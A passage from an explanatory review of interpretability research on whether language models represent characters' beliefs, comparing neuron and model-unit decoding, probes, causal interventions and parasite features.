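The evidence for emotion is closest to that for belief, and it includes results from a frontier model. There is weaker evidence that models attribute emotions to a particular person, and the clearest results on this come from reading activations. No experiment on desires or intentions is comparable to the router test with its mismatched donor colour. To test desires, a researcher could write a conversation about two campers who want different items, then swap in activations from a question about a different pair. If the swap transferred only whose desire to report, the model would name the item that the selected camper wants in the original conversation.

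## Comparing model representations with the human brain

Researchers borrowed false-photograph stories and localizers from studies of the human brain. Some now compare brains and language models directly to find out whether the two track beliefs in similar ways. A model could resemble the brain in three ways: a classifier might be able to read the same information from both, each might have a dedicated network for reasoning about minds, or the model's activations might predict people's brain activity as they read the same text. For beliefs, researchers have shown only that a classifier can read similar information from both.

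### Belief in brain scans and single neurons

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which reflect the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. When people think about what someone else believes, activity rises in several areas, including the temporoparietal junction (above and behind each ear) and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (high behind the forehead). *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* pooled results from many imaging experiments and found both areas consistently active.

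The right temporoparietal junction responds very specifically to thoughts and beliefs, according to *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025). Its network responds strongly when a passage turns to someone's mental state, but not when the reader has to make a similar inference about a physical representation. The medial prefrontal cortex is less selective. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes a study in which this region responded equally to stories about a person's thoughts and stories about their appearance or bodily sensations.

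Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, recorded from 212 single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. The 11 participants listened to short stories and answered questions while awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators, mostly for tremor or Parkinson's disease. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table. Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The question is "Where does Tom think the jar is?"

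Of the 212 neurons, 49 (23%) responded differently depending on whether the character's belief was true or false. About five would have passed the statistical test by chance. A linear classifier using these 49 neurons distinguished the two kinds of story with 78% accuracy.

In the true-belief version, you open the jar but leave it on the table, so a neuron's activity could differ between the versions simply because the jar moved in one of them. The researchers therefore added stories in which Tom watches the move through a window, so that his belief is true even though the jar has moved. The classifier still reached 77% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, on stories about physical representations such as photographs. In recordings of 112 more neurons from four other patients, a classifier for other people's beliefs also performed at chance on the patients' own imagined beliefs.

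The classifier was more accurate when patients answered correctly (72%) than when they answered incorrectly (56%). Average firing did not differ between right and wrong answers. The researchers take this as evidence against lapses of attention as the explanation, although a lapse might blur the pattern of firing without changing the average.

These results still don't show that the neurons represent where Tom thinks the jar is. His belief is false exactly when he doesn't know about the move, so the neurons might signal only that he missed something. The classifier also identified the type of item a belief involved, such as food or an animal, with 64% accuracy (chance was 50%), but the story's topic may also indicate the type of item. The electrodes were somewhat behind the areas that imaging studies associate with theory of mind, so these neurons are probably near those areas or outside them.

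### The same test on language models

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, adapted the stories for models from the Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 families, with up to 40 billion weights. They used 76 stories in true-belief and false-belief pairs. In one pair, you and Ned take a photo of an apple on a tree, and the wind then blows the apple to the ground. Ned sees the apple fall in one story and leaves beforehand in the other. The paper gives story lengths as 81 to 191 words, but these must be characters, since one of its printed examples has exactly 81 characters.

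The researchers treated each entry of a layer's output vector as an artificial neuron. Each story had a true-belief and a false-belief version, with the same question for both. For each neuron, they averaged the activation over the words of the question and tested whether this average differed between true-belief and false-belief stories. They also trained a logistic regression on all the neurons in a layer, keeping both versions of a story together in either the training set or the test set.

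| | Human neurons | Model units |
|---|---|---|
| Share that distinguished true from false belief | 23% | 3.9% in models with at least 12 billion weights, 0.6% in smaller ones |
| Classifier accuracy | 78% | 75% in the larger models, 67% in the smaller ones |
| Accuracy with the words of the story scrambled | No test | 55% |
| Accuracy on photographs and similar stories | 50% | No test |
| Accuracy when patients or models answered correctly / incorrectly | 72% / 56% | No test |

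Each model's share is an average from its best layer. Falcon-40B had the highest share, 6.3% in layer 25, and the highest classifier accuracy, 81%.

The shares of responsive units are hard to interpret because the researchers counted a unit as responsive if its p-value was below 0.05 and describe no correction for testing thousands of units. If the stories were independent, 5% of units would pass by chance, more than the 3.9% they found. The real chance rate is probably lower, because the two versions of a story are nearly the same and the test ignores the pairing. The scrambled stories are a better baseline, and the larger models had significantly fewer responsive units with scrambled stories than with intact ones.

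Scrambling the words also removes any indication of whether Ned saw the apple fall. The control therefore shows that the signal depends on the story's content, but not that the signal represents a belief. The classifier had an easier task than a probe for the protagonist label, because it could reach 100% accuracy from perceptual access alone.

As with Mistral, decodable information did not guarantee correct answers. The smaller models answered false-belief questions at or below chance, yet the classifier reached 67%. Jamali, Williams and Cai suggest that the units predict a model's performance, partly because responsive units differed more between conditions in stories that the classifier labelled correctly, but this links the units to the classifier's accuracy rather than the model's. Models with more responsive units answered false-belief questions better, but they also tended to be larger.

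Later work with probes and interventions has gone much further than this early study, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor Steele and colleagues compared their results with brain recordings.

### Whether models have a dedicated network for minds

Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for four domains, each of which also has its own network in the human brain. They suggest that separation stops different computations from interfering with each other, both while a system processes a text and while it learns. Specialisation in the brain has also been explained as a way to save energy, because only a few neurons need to be active at a time, but language models are under no pressure to do this.

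This argument applies to social reasoning in general and doesn't predict a special network for beliefs. The researchers used no brain recordings. They assigned each task to the brain network that probably supports it, and they note that many of these tasks have not been tested in a scanner.

Studies that use localizers have produced mixed results. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, found specialised units for social abilities in some models but not others. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, trained a model to encourage neighbouring units to respond alike, as they often do in the brain. In this model, 598 units responded more to false-belief questions than to false-photograph questions.

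The difference was small. Its size, d′, was 0.15, where d′ is the difference between two average responses divided by their spread. If the responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best possible cut-off for a single unit would identify the type of question with probability

Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.075) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely better than guessing. The result was highly significant (p < 0.001) because the difference was consistent across the 598 units, but units that training has made similar to their neighbours are not independent evidence.

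### Predicting brain activity from a model

An encoding model tests for a direct mapping. People listen to a story in a scanner, and a language model reads the same story. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, the researcher finds the weights w that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − w·xₜ)² + λ‖w‖².

Here yₜ is the voxel's activity at time t, xₜ contains the language model's activations for the preceding words, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on new stories.

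*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this for theory of mind. The researchers used prompts or extra training to turn each of three models into six "experts", including a social one told to focus on emotions, intentions, beliefs and relationships. They then used fMRI data from 62 people to test whether each expert predicted activity in its matching brain region better than the other experts did. The matching experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, significantly so in 12.

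The study gives little information about belief. The main result averages over all the experts, and the social region comes from brain studies that mention any of several terms, from "theory of mind" to "face". The matching experts' correlations with brain activity were only about 0.001 higher than those of the others. In the one case where the researchers checked, this advantage did not grow when they included only the parts of the story about the region's own domain. The social expert may therefore predict social regions better for reasons unrelated to what the characters are thinking.

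In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) respond to the criticism that studies comparing language models with the brain relate one black box to another. They split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into features that are easier to interpret, then used these to predict brain activity in eight people who heard 200 separate sentences. One group of voxels responded to content about people, which covers far more than beliefs. The analysis included only the left hemisphere, so it excluded the right temporoparietal junction. For voxels that responded to difficult sentences, the features predicted activity no better than surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are.

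High correlations with brain data can also be easy to obtain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) found that general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro could produce patterns of activity across brain regions that correlated with human data at about 0.93. It argues that such a correlation does not show that a model uses the same cognitive process as humans.

There appears to be no published study that uses a model's activations during false-belief stories to predict brain activity in people who read the same stories. Such a study could measure how much a belief direction improves the prediction:

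gain = R²(controls + belief direction) − R²(controls),

where R² is the share of the variation in brain activity that the encoding model explains in new stories. The controls should include surprisal, mentions of people, the true state of the story world and what each character saw. Without them, a voxel that responded whenever a person appeared in the text could seem to track beliefs.

Separating beliefs from other social content looks feasible. In *Common and distinct neural correlates of social interaction processing* (Miao, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 231 people rated stories moment by moment for social interaction and for how much the stories engaged theory of mind. The two ratings correlated at only 0.32. The researchers related both ratings to brain activity in 90 other people, but the ratings don't show what each character believes.

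### What a shared signal can show

Similar decoding accuracy is very weak evidence that two systems compute beliefs in the same way. The question "Where does Tom think the jar is?" has different answers in the true-belief and false-belief stories, so a system that answers both correctly must be in a different internal state each time. A good enough classifier could find this difference in any system that solves the task, even a short program that stores the jar's two locations and a flag for whether Tom saw the move. A classifier that read the flag would be right every time, and would do better than the classifiers for human neurons or language models.

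The human brain and language models both distinguish true from false beliefs, so it is more informative to compare where a classifier or mechanism stops working. In the human recordings, the classifier for beliefs failed on photographs, but the attention heads that Sahin studied affect answers about beliefs and photographs in the same way. This suggests that the two systems differ. The comparison is inexact because the recordings come from a small part of the brain, and neurons elsewhere might treat beliefs and photographs alike.

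Similar selectivity can still help researchers decide which parts of a model to examine. The 2023 study found responsive units mainly in the middle and later layers, and Zhu and colleagues later found their best heads in the middle layers of Mistral. Selectivity can also mislead researchers, because ablating the units that a localizer selects has harmed answers to questions about beliefs little or no more than ablating control units.

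Models can also suggest experiments on people. Han and colleagues propose using them to predict which brain networks a new task will engage, and note that information is much easier to follow between parts of a model than between brain networks. For example, the router that Steele and colleagues found suggests looking for neurons that signal whether a question is about a belief or about reality. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues found 42 neurons that distinguished questions about beliefs from questions about physical representations. But those questions also differed in wording, so a follow-up study would need to vary the wording within each type of question.

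## Judging whether a decoded state is a representation of belief

Researchers have found internal states that vary with what a character believes, and interventions show that some of these states affect the model's answers. Whether such a state represents a belief depends on what standards a representation of belief must meet. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for a model's own beliefs. They were looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Steele and colleagues mention the standards but take no position on whether their router meets them.

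The standards need some changes before they fit a state that stands for someone else's belief, such as Noor's belief about the milk.

| Standard | For the model's own beliefs | For its representation of Noor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer | Matches what Noor believes, even when she is wrong |
| Coherence | Consistent across negations, rewordings and combinations of statements | Consistent for Noor, but other characters can disagree with her |
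| Uniformity | Readable in the same way whatever the subject | Readable in the same way for any character, however she formed the belief |
| Use | Guides what the model writes | Guides what the model expects Noor to say and do, but not its answers about reality |

### Testing the four standards on a character's belief

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. The label for a character's belief already depends on a judgement of reasonableness, because the story's author decides what a sensible person would conclude from what Noor perceived. A fair test would therefore use only stories where human readers agree on what the character believes, and would include the version with a third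 drink, which rules out the two simpler cues.

Coherence works differently for other people's beliefs. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. But let b(A) be the decoded probability that Noor believes A. If her beliefs are consistent, then

b(A) + b(not A) ≤ 1,

and the sum can be far below 1, because she may have no opinion. Someone who has never heard of the pitcher believes neither that it contains oat milk nor that it doesn't. A researcher could add such a person to the story and check that the sum falls for her. If it stays near 1, the probe is probably reading a fact about the pitcher. The probe should also be able to report that Noor believes in oat milk and her coworker in almond milk.

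Rewording a statement should usually leave the decoded belief unchanged, but the belief can differ when the agent doesn't know that both wordings describe the same thing. Suppose Noor doesn't know that the customer owns the café. She can believe that the customer ordered oat milk without believing that the owner did. A record of the facts wouldn't distinguish the two statements, so this pair is a good test of whether a state represents her point of view. Coherence alone is weak evidence, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, because many properties other than truth are coherent. For example, a record of what is actually in the pitcher would also be coherent.

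They also discuss whether beliefs should be stable over time, but leave the question open for language models. The requirement is clearer in a story, where Noor's belief should change only when she learns or infers something. A researcher could stop the story after each sentence, ask what she believes, and check whether the decoded answer changes at the right sentences.

Uniformity matters because researchers want to read beliefs in cases they did not train on. Herrmann and Levinstein see some evidence that a model's own beliefs are not represented uniformly, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. To test uniformity for a character's belief, a researcher could train a probe on stories in which the character sees or misses an event, then apply it unchanged to stories in which the character hears about the event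 or infers it. In existing work, the router kept working when the verb changed from "believes" to "reckons", but the pointer for retrieving an answer lay in substantially different subspaces in CausalToM and BigToM.

Use is hard to test for a model's own beliefs because their effects depend on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that accurate beliefs would help a model both to inform people and to deceive them. Use is easier to test for Noor's beliefs because the story includes her aims. If an intervention makes the model attribute to Noor a belief that the pitcher contains almond milk, the model should also predict that she will look for oat milk, since the customer asked for it. It should predict that she will say "almond" if asked what the pitcher contains, but its own answer to that question should stay the same. Steele and colleagues measured beliefs only through the colour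 a model names and did not test predictions about actions.

Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss Jacqueline Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. They consider it redundant for a model's own beliefs, but it is useful here because Noor can be wrong about the milk and the model can be wrong about what Noor believes. If a state represents her belief and the model uses it, the state should often be wrong when the model's answer about her is wrong. The probe on Mistral's best head fails this test because it was right in many false-belief cases that the model answered incorrectly.

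### Why a good probe can fail on new statements

In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann tested a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

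Levinstein and Herrmann argue that filling gaps in the training data would not ensure that a probe detects truth. A probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can confidently label only clear and settled statements. Among those, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Adding negated statements removes one source of confusion, but nobody can confidently label many of the statements that would separate truth from these other properties. Training a probe to give coherent outputs, without any truth labels, does not solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe of this kind, designed by Collin Burns and colleagues, was also unreliable on negated statements.

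A belief probe could fail in the same way. Suppose it detects only whether a statement mentions the drink that the model associates with Noor. If she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, the probe correctly labels "The pitcher contains oat milk" as something she believes, but it gives "The pitcher does not contain oat milk" the same label. It would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong, so its accuracy would be 50% on an equal mix of the two. Negated statements therefore help distinguish a probe that detects Noor's beliefs from one that detects an association between her name and a drink.

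Even if a probe fails on negated statements, the model might still encode beliefs about them along another direction. A researcher could train a new probe on data that includes negations, then test it on another form of statement, such as the disjunction "The pitcher contains either oat milk or soy milk".

Story writers have an advantage over researchers who study truth because they can decide what a character believes. They can make the believed drink differ, one at a time, from the true one, the first one mentioned, the one the character wants and the one most people would expect. This works only when the belief is clear. If Noor half-hears a remark about the milk, or suspects a swap without being sure, readers may disagree about what she believes. A probe trained on clear cases might be unreliable on those, and nobody would have labels to check it with.

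### Whether a flexible map can find any algorithm

Interventions avoid some of the problems of probes but have a similar weakness. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations into new coordinates, then swaps some of those coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any reversible function can replace the rotation.

They proved that some such map will then align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that some activation at each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. For example, if the activations still contain the whole story about Sally, a flexible enough map can recover the story, compute the algorithm's answer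 after the swap, and produce activations that lead to that answer. The map then does the computation about Sally, and the network only outputs the word.

This also happened in practice with networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". An eight-layer non-linear map aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with Pythia-410M throughout training, even when the model's weights were still random. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

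The fit failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this kind of generalisation central to their reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map gives a researcher the right control over it. But they think an implementation explains behaviour only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For belief tracking, this means testing a map on new names, objects and ways of learning about an event.

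Steele and colleagues anticipated the objection and took four precautions. They restricted the map to a linear subspace, compared its effects with those of random subspaces, and removed the routers from ordinary runs. They also set the threshold for counting two routers as separate before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The 2025 theorem does not cover their results because they used only linear maps. This restriction also has some experimental support, since linear maps fitted Pythia-410M well only once the model was fully trained. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify preferring linear maps on theoretical grounds, and in some cases even these maps scored higher than the model itself.

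Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, later showed that linear maps can be misleading too. Suppose that u is a direction that records whether Noor saw the swap but that later layers ignore, and that v is a direction that pushes the answer towards oat milk. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Training might choose the direction halfway between them, r = (u + v)/√2. If the donor story differs from the recipient only by an amount δ along u, swapping along r gives

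h_new = h + r(r·δu) = h + (δ/2)(u + v).

The swap has moved the activations by δ/2 along v, although the two stories did not differ in that direction. If δ is large enough, the answer changes to oat milk. The swap itself has created this connection between u and the answer, but it looks as if the model uses u to choose the drink.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found one in Pythia-1B that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, which a competent model of English should not do. Rotations alone had a weaker effect than maps that could also stretch two of the dimensions. Steele and colleagues used only rotations, so their results are less exposed to this problem, but Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

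Random subspaces are a weak comparison because they haven't been trained to change the answer. A fairer comparison would be a subspace trained the same way to follow a nonsensical rule, such as that Anna's belief depends on whether the object is a cup or a bowl. Fixing a limit in advance stops researchers from adjusting it to suit their results, but a trained parasite feature could still meet it. Transfer between questions about belief and reality doesn't rule out a parasite feature for the value slot either, because that slot may only control the colour word.

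Removing a subspace is a more informative test than changing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Changing it could turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. In contrast, removing the routers left the models almost unable to answer the matching questions. This is good evidence that the models use the router directions, but it doesn't test the value slot.

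Swapping whole activation vectors also avoids the problem, because the swap can change v only if the two stories already differ along it. The main CausalToM experiments used such swaps. For trained subspaces, Sutter and colleagues suggest plotting ordinary inputs in the subspace and testing which output each region produces. If the router is genuine, activations from unaltered questions about belief should already lie in the region where the model reports beliefs, and those from questions about reality in the region where it reports facts.

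### Three readings of the evidence

Even if a model uses a subspace, researchers can disagree about what the subspace represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries the information, and its content, what the information is about. Interventions can locate a vehicle and still leave its content unclear. The same activations might mean "Carol believes the cup is blue", "blue goes with Carol" or "the cup is blue in some situation other than the real one".

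The most ambitious interpretation is that the model tracks mental states. Some evidence supports this: changing which painter Carol saw almost always changes the model's answer about her belief, and beliefs the model has to infer share part of their representation with beliefs stated in the text. Without the belief router, models tend to report the facts when asked about a belief. However, the model might only be tracking what Carol could see and deriving its answer from that.

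According to functionalism, what makes something a mental state is what causes it and what it causes. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar view of representation, in which an internal state gets its content from its role in a computation. Suppose Carol sees a blue cup, and someone repaints it behind her back. A functionalist would say that a model's internal state represents her belief if it arises from what she saw, stays the same after the repainting, and causes the model to output that she thinks the cup is blue. On this view, having such a state may be all that tracking a belief involves, and people may attribute beliefs in much the same way.

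The reply is only as strong as the evidence that the state plays the whole role. People form beliefs by seeing, hearing, remembering and inferring, and beliefs affect what they do, what they say and what surprises them. The experiments have mostly varied what a character sees or what the text says she believes, and measured a single word. A direct test would change the colour that the model attributes to Carol from blue to red, then ask which lid she will choose if she wants one that matches the cup. If the model then answered that Carol thinks the cup is red but still predicted that she would choose the blue lid, that would count against this reading.

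On a more modest reading, the model binds values to names and uses statements about visibility to decide which value goes with which name. This explains the CausalToM results and the selective-visibility stories with mechanisms that models also use for plain lists of facts, so it doesn't require a separate component for representing minds.

This reading cannot easily explain correct answers about people who see the same thing but draw different conclusions. Suppose Carol and Dan both see a sealed tin with a green sticker. Carol thinks that green stickers mean tea and yellow ones mean coffee, and Dan thinks the opposite. Each name appears with both drinks, and both characters see the same thing, so a model cannot work out who expects tea from name-drink pairings or visibility alone. If a model answered correctly for both characters, and a subspace found with ordinary visibility stories also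 controlled these answers, that would be evidence against simple binding under visibility cues.

The remaining possibility is that models have a general mechanism for representing situations other than the real one, and that they use it for belief among other things. Text often describes paintings, plans, memories and hypotheticals, so a model would benefit from a common way to keep them separate from the facts. Small models use a partly shared format for these contexts, and belief does not stand out from the others. In another model, a group of attention heads affects answers about outdated beliefs and outdated photographs in the same way. A general mechanism would also explain why the value slot has no marker for belief.

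To test whether the belief router is part of a general device, a researcher could remove it from ordinary runs and ask the model about beliefs, paintings, photographs and hypotheticals, with questions matched for wording and difficulty. If only the answers about beliefs got worse, the router would not be part of such a device. If all the answers got worse by the same amount, the router would not be specific to minds. A functionalist could still say that it helps to represent a belief whenever the question is about one, just as the adding circuit in a shop's till represents prices even though it could also add weights.
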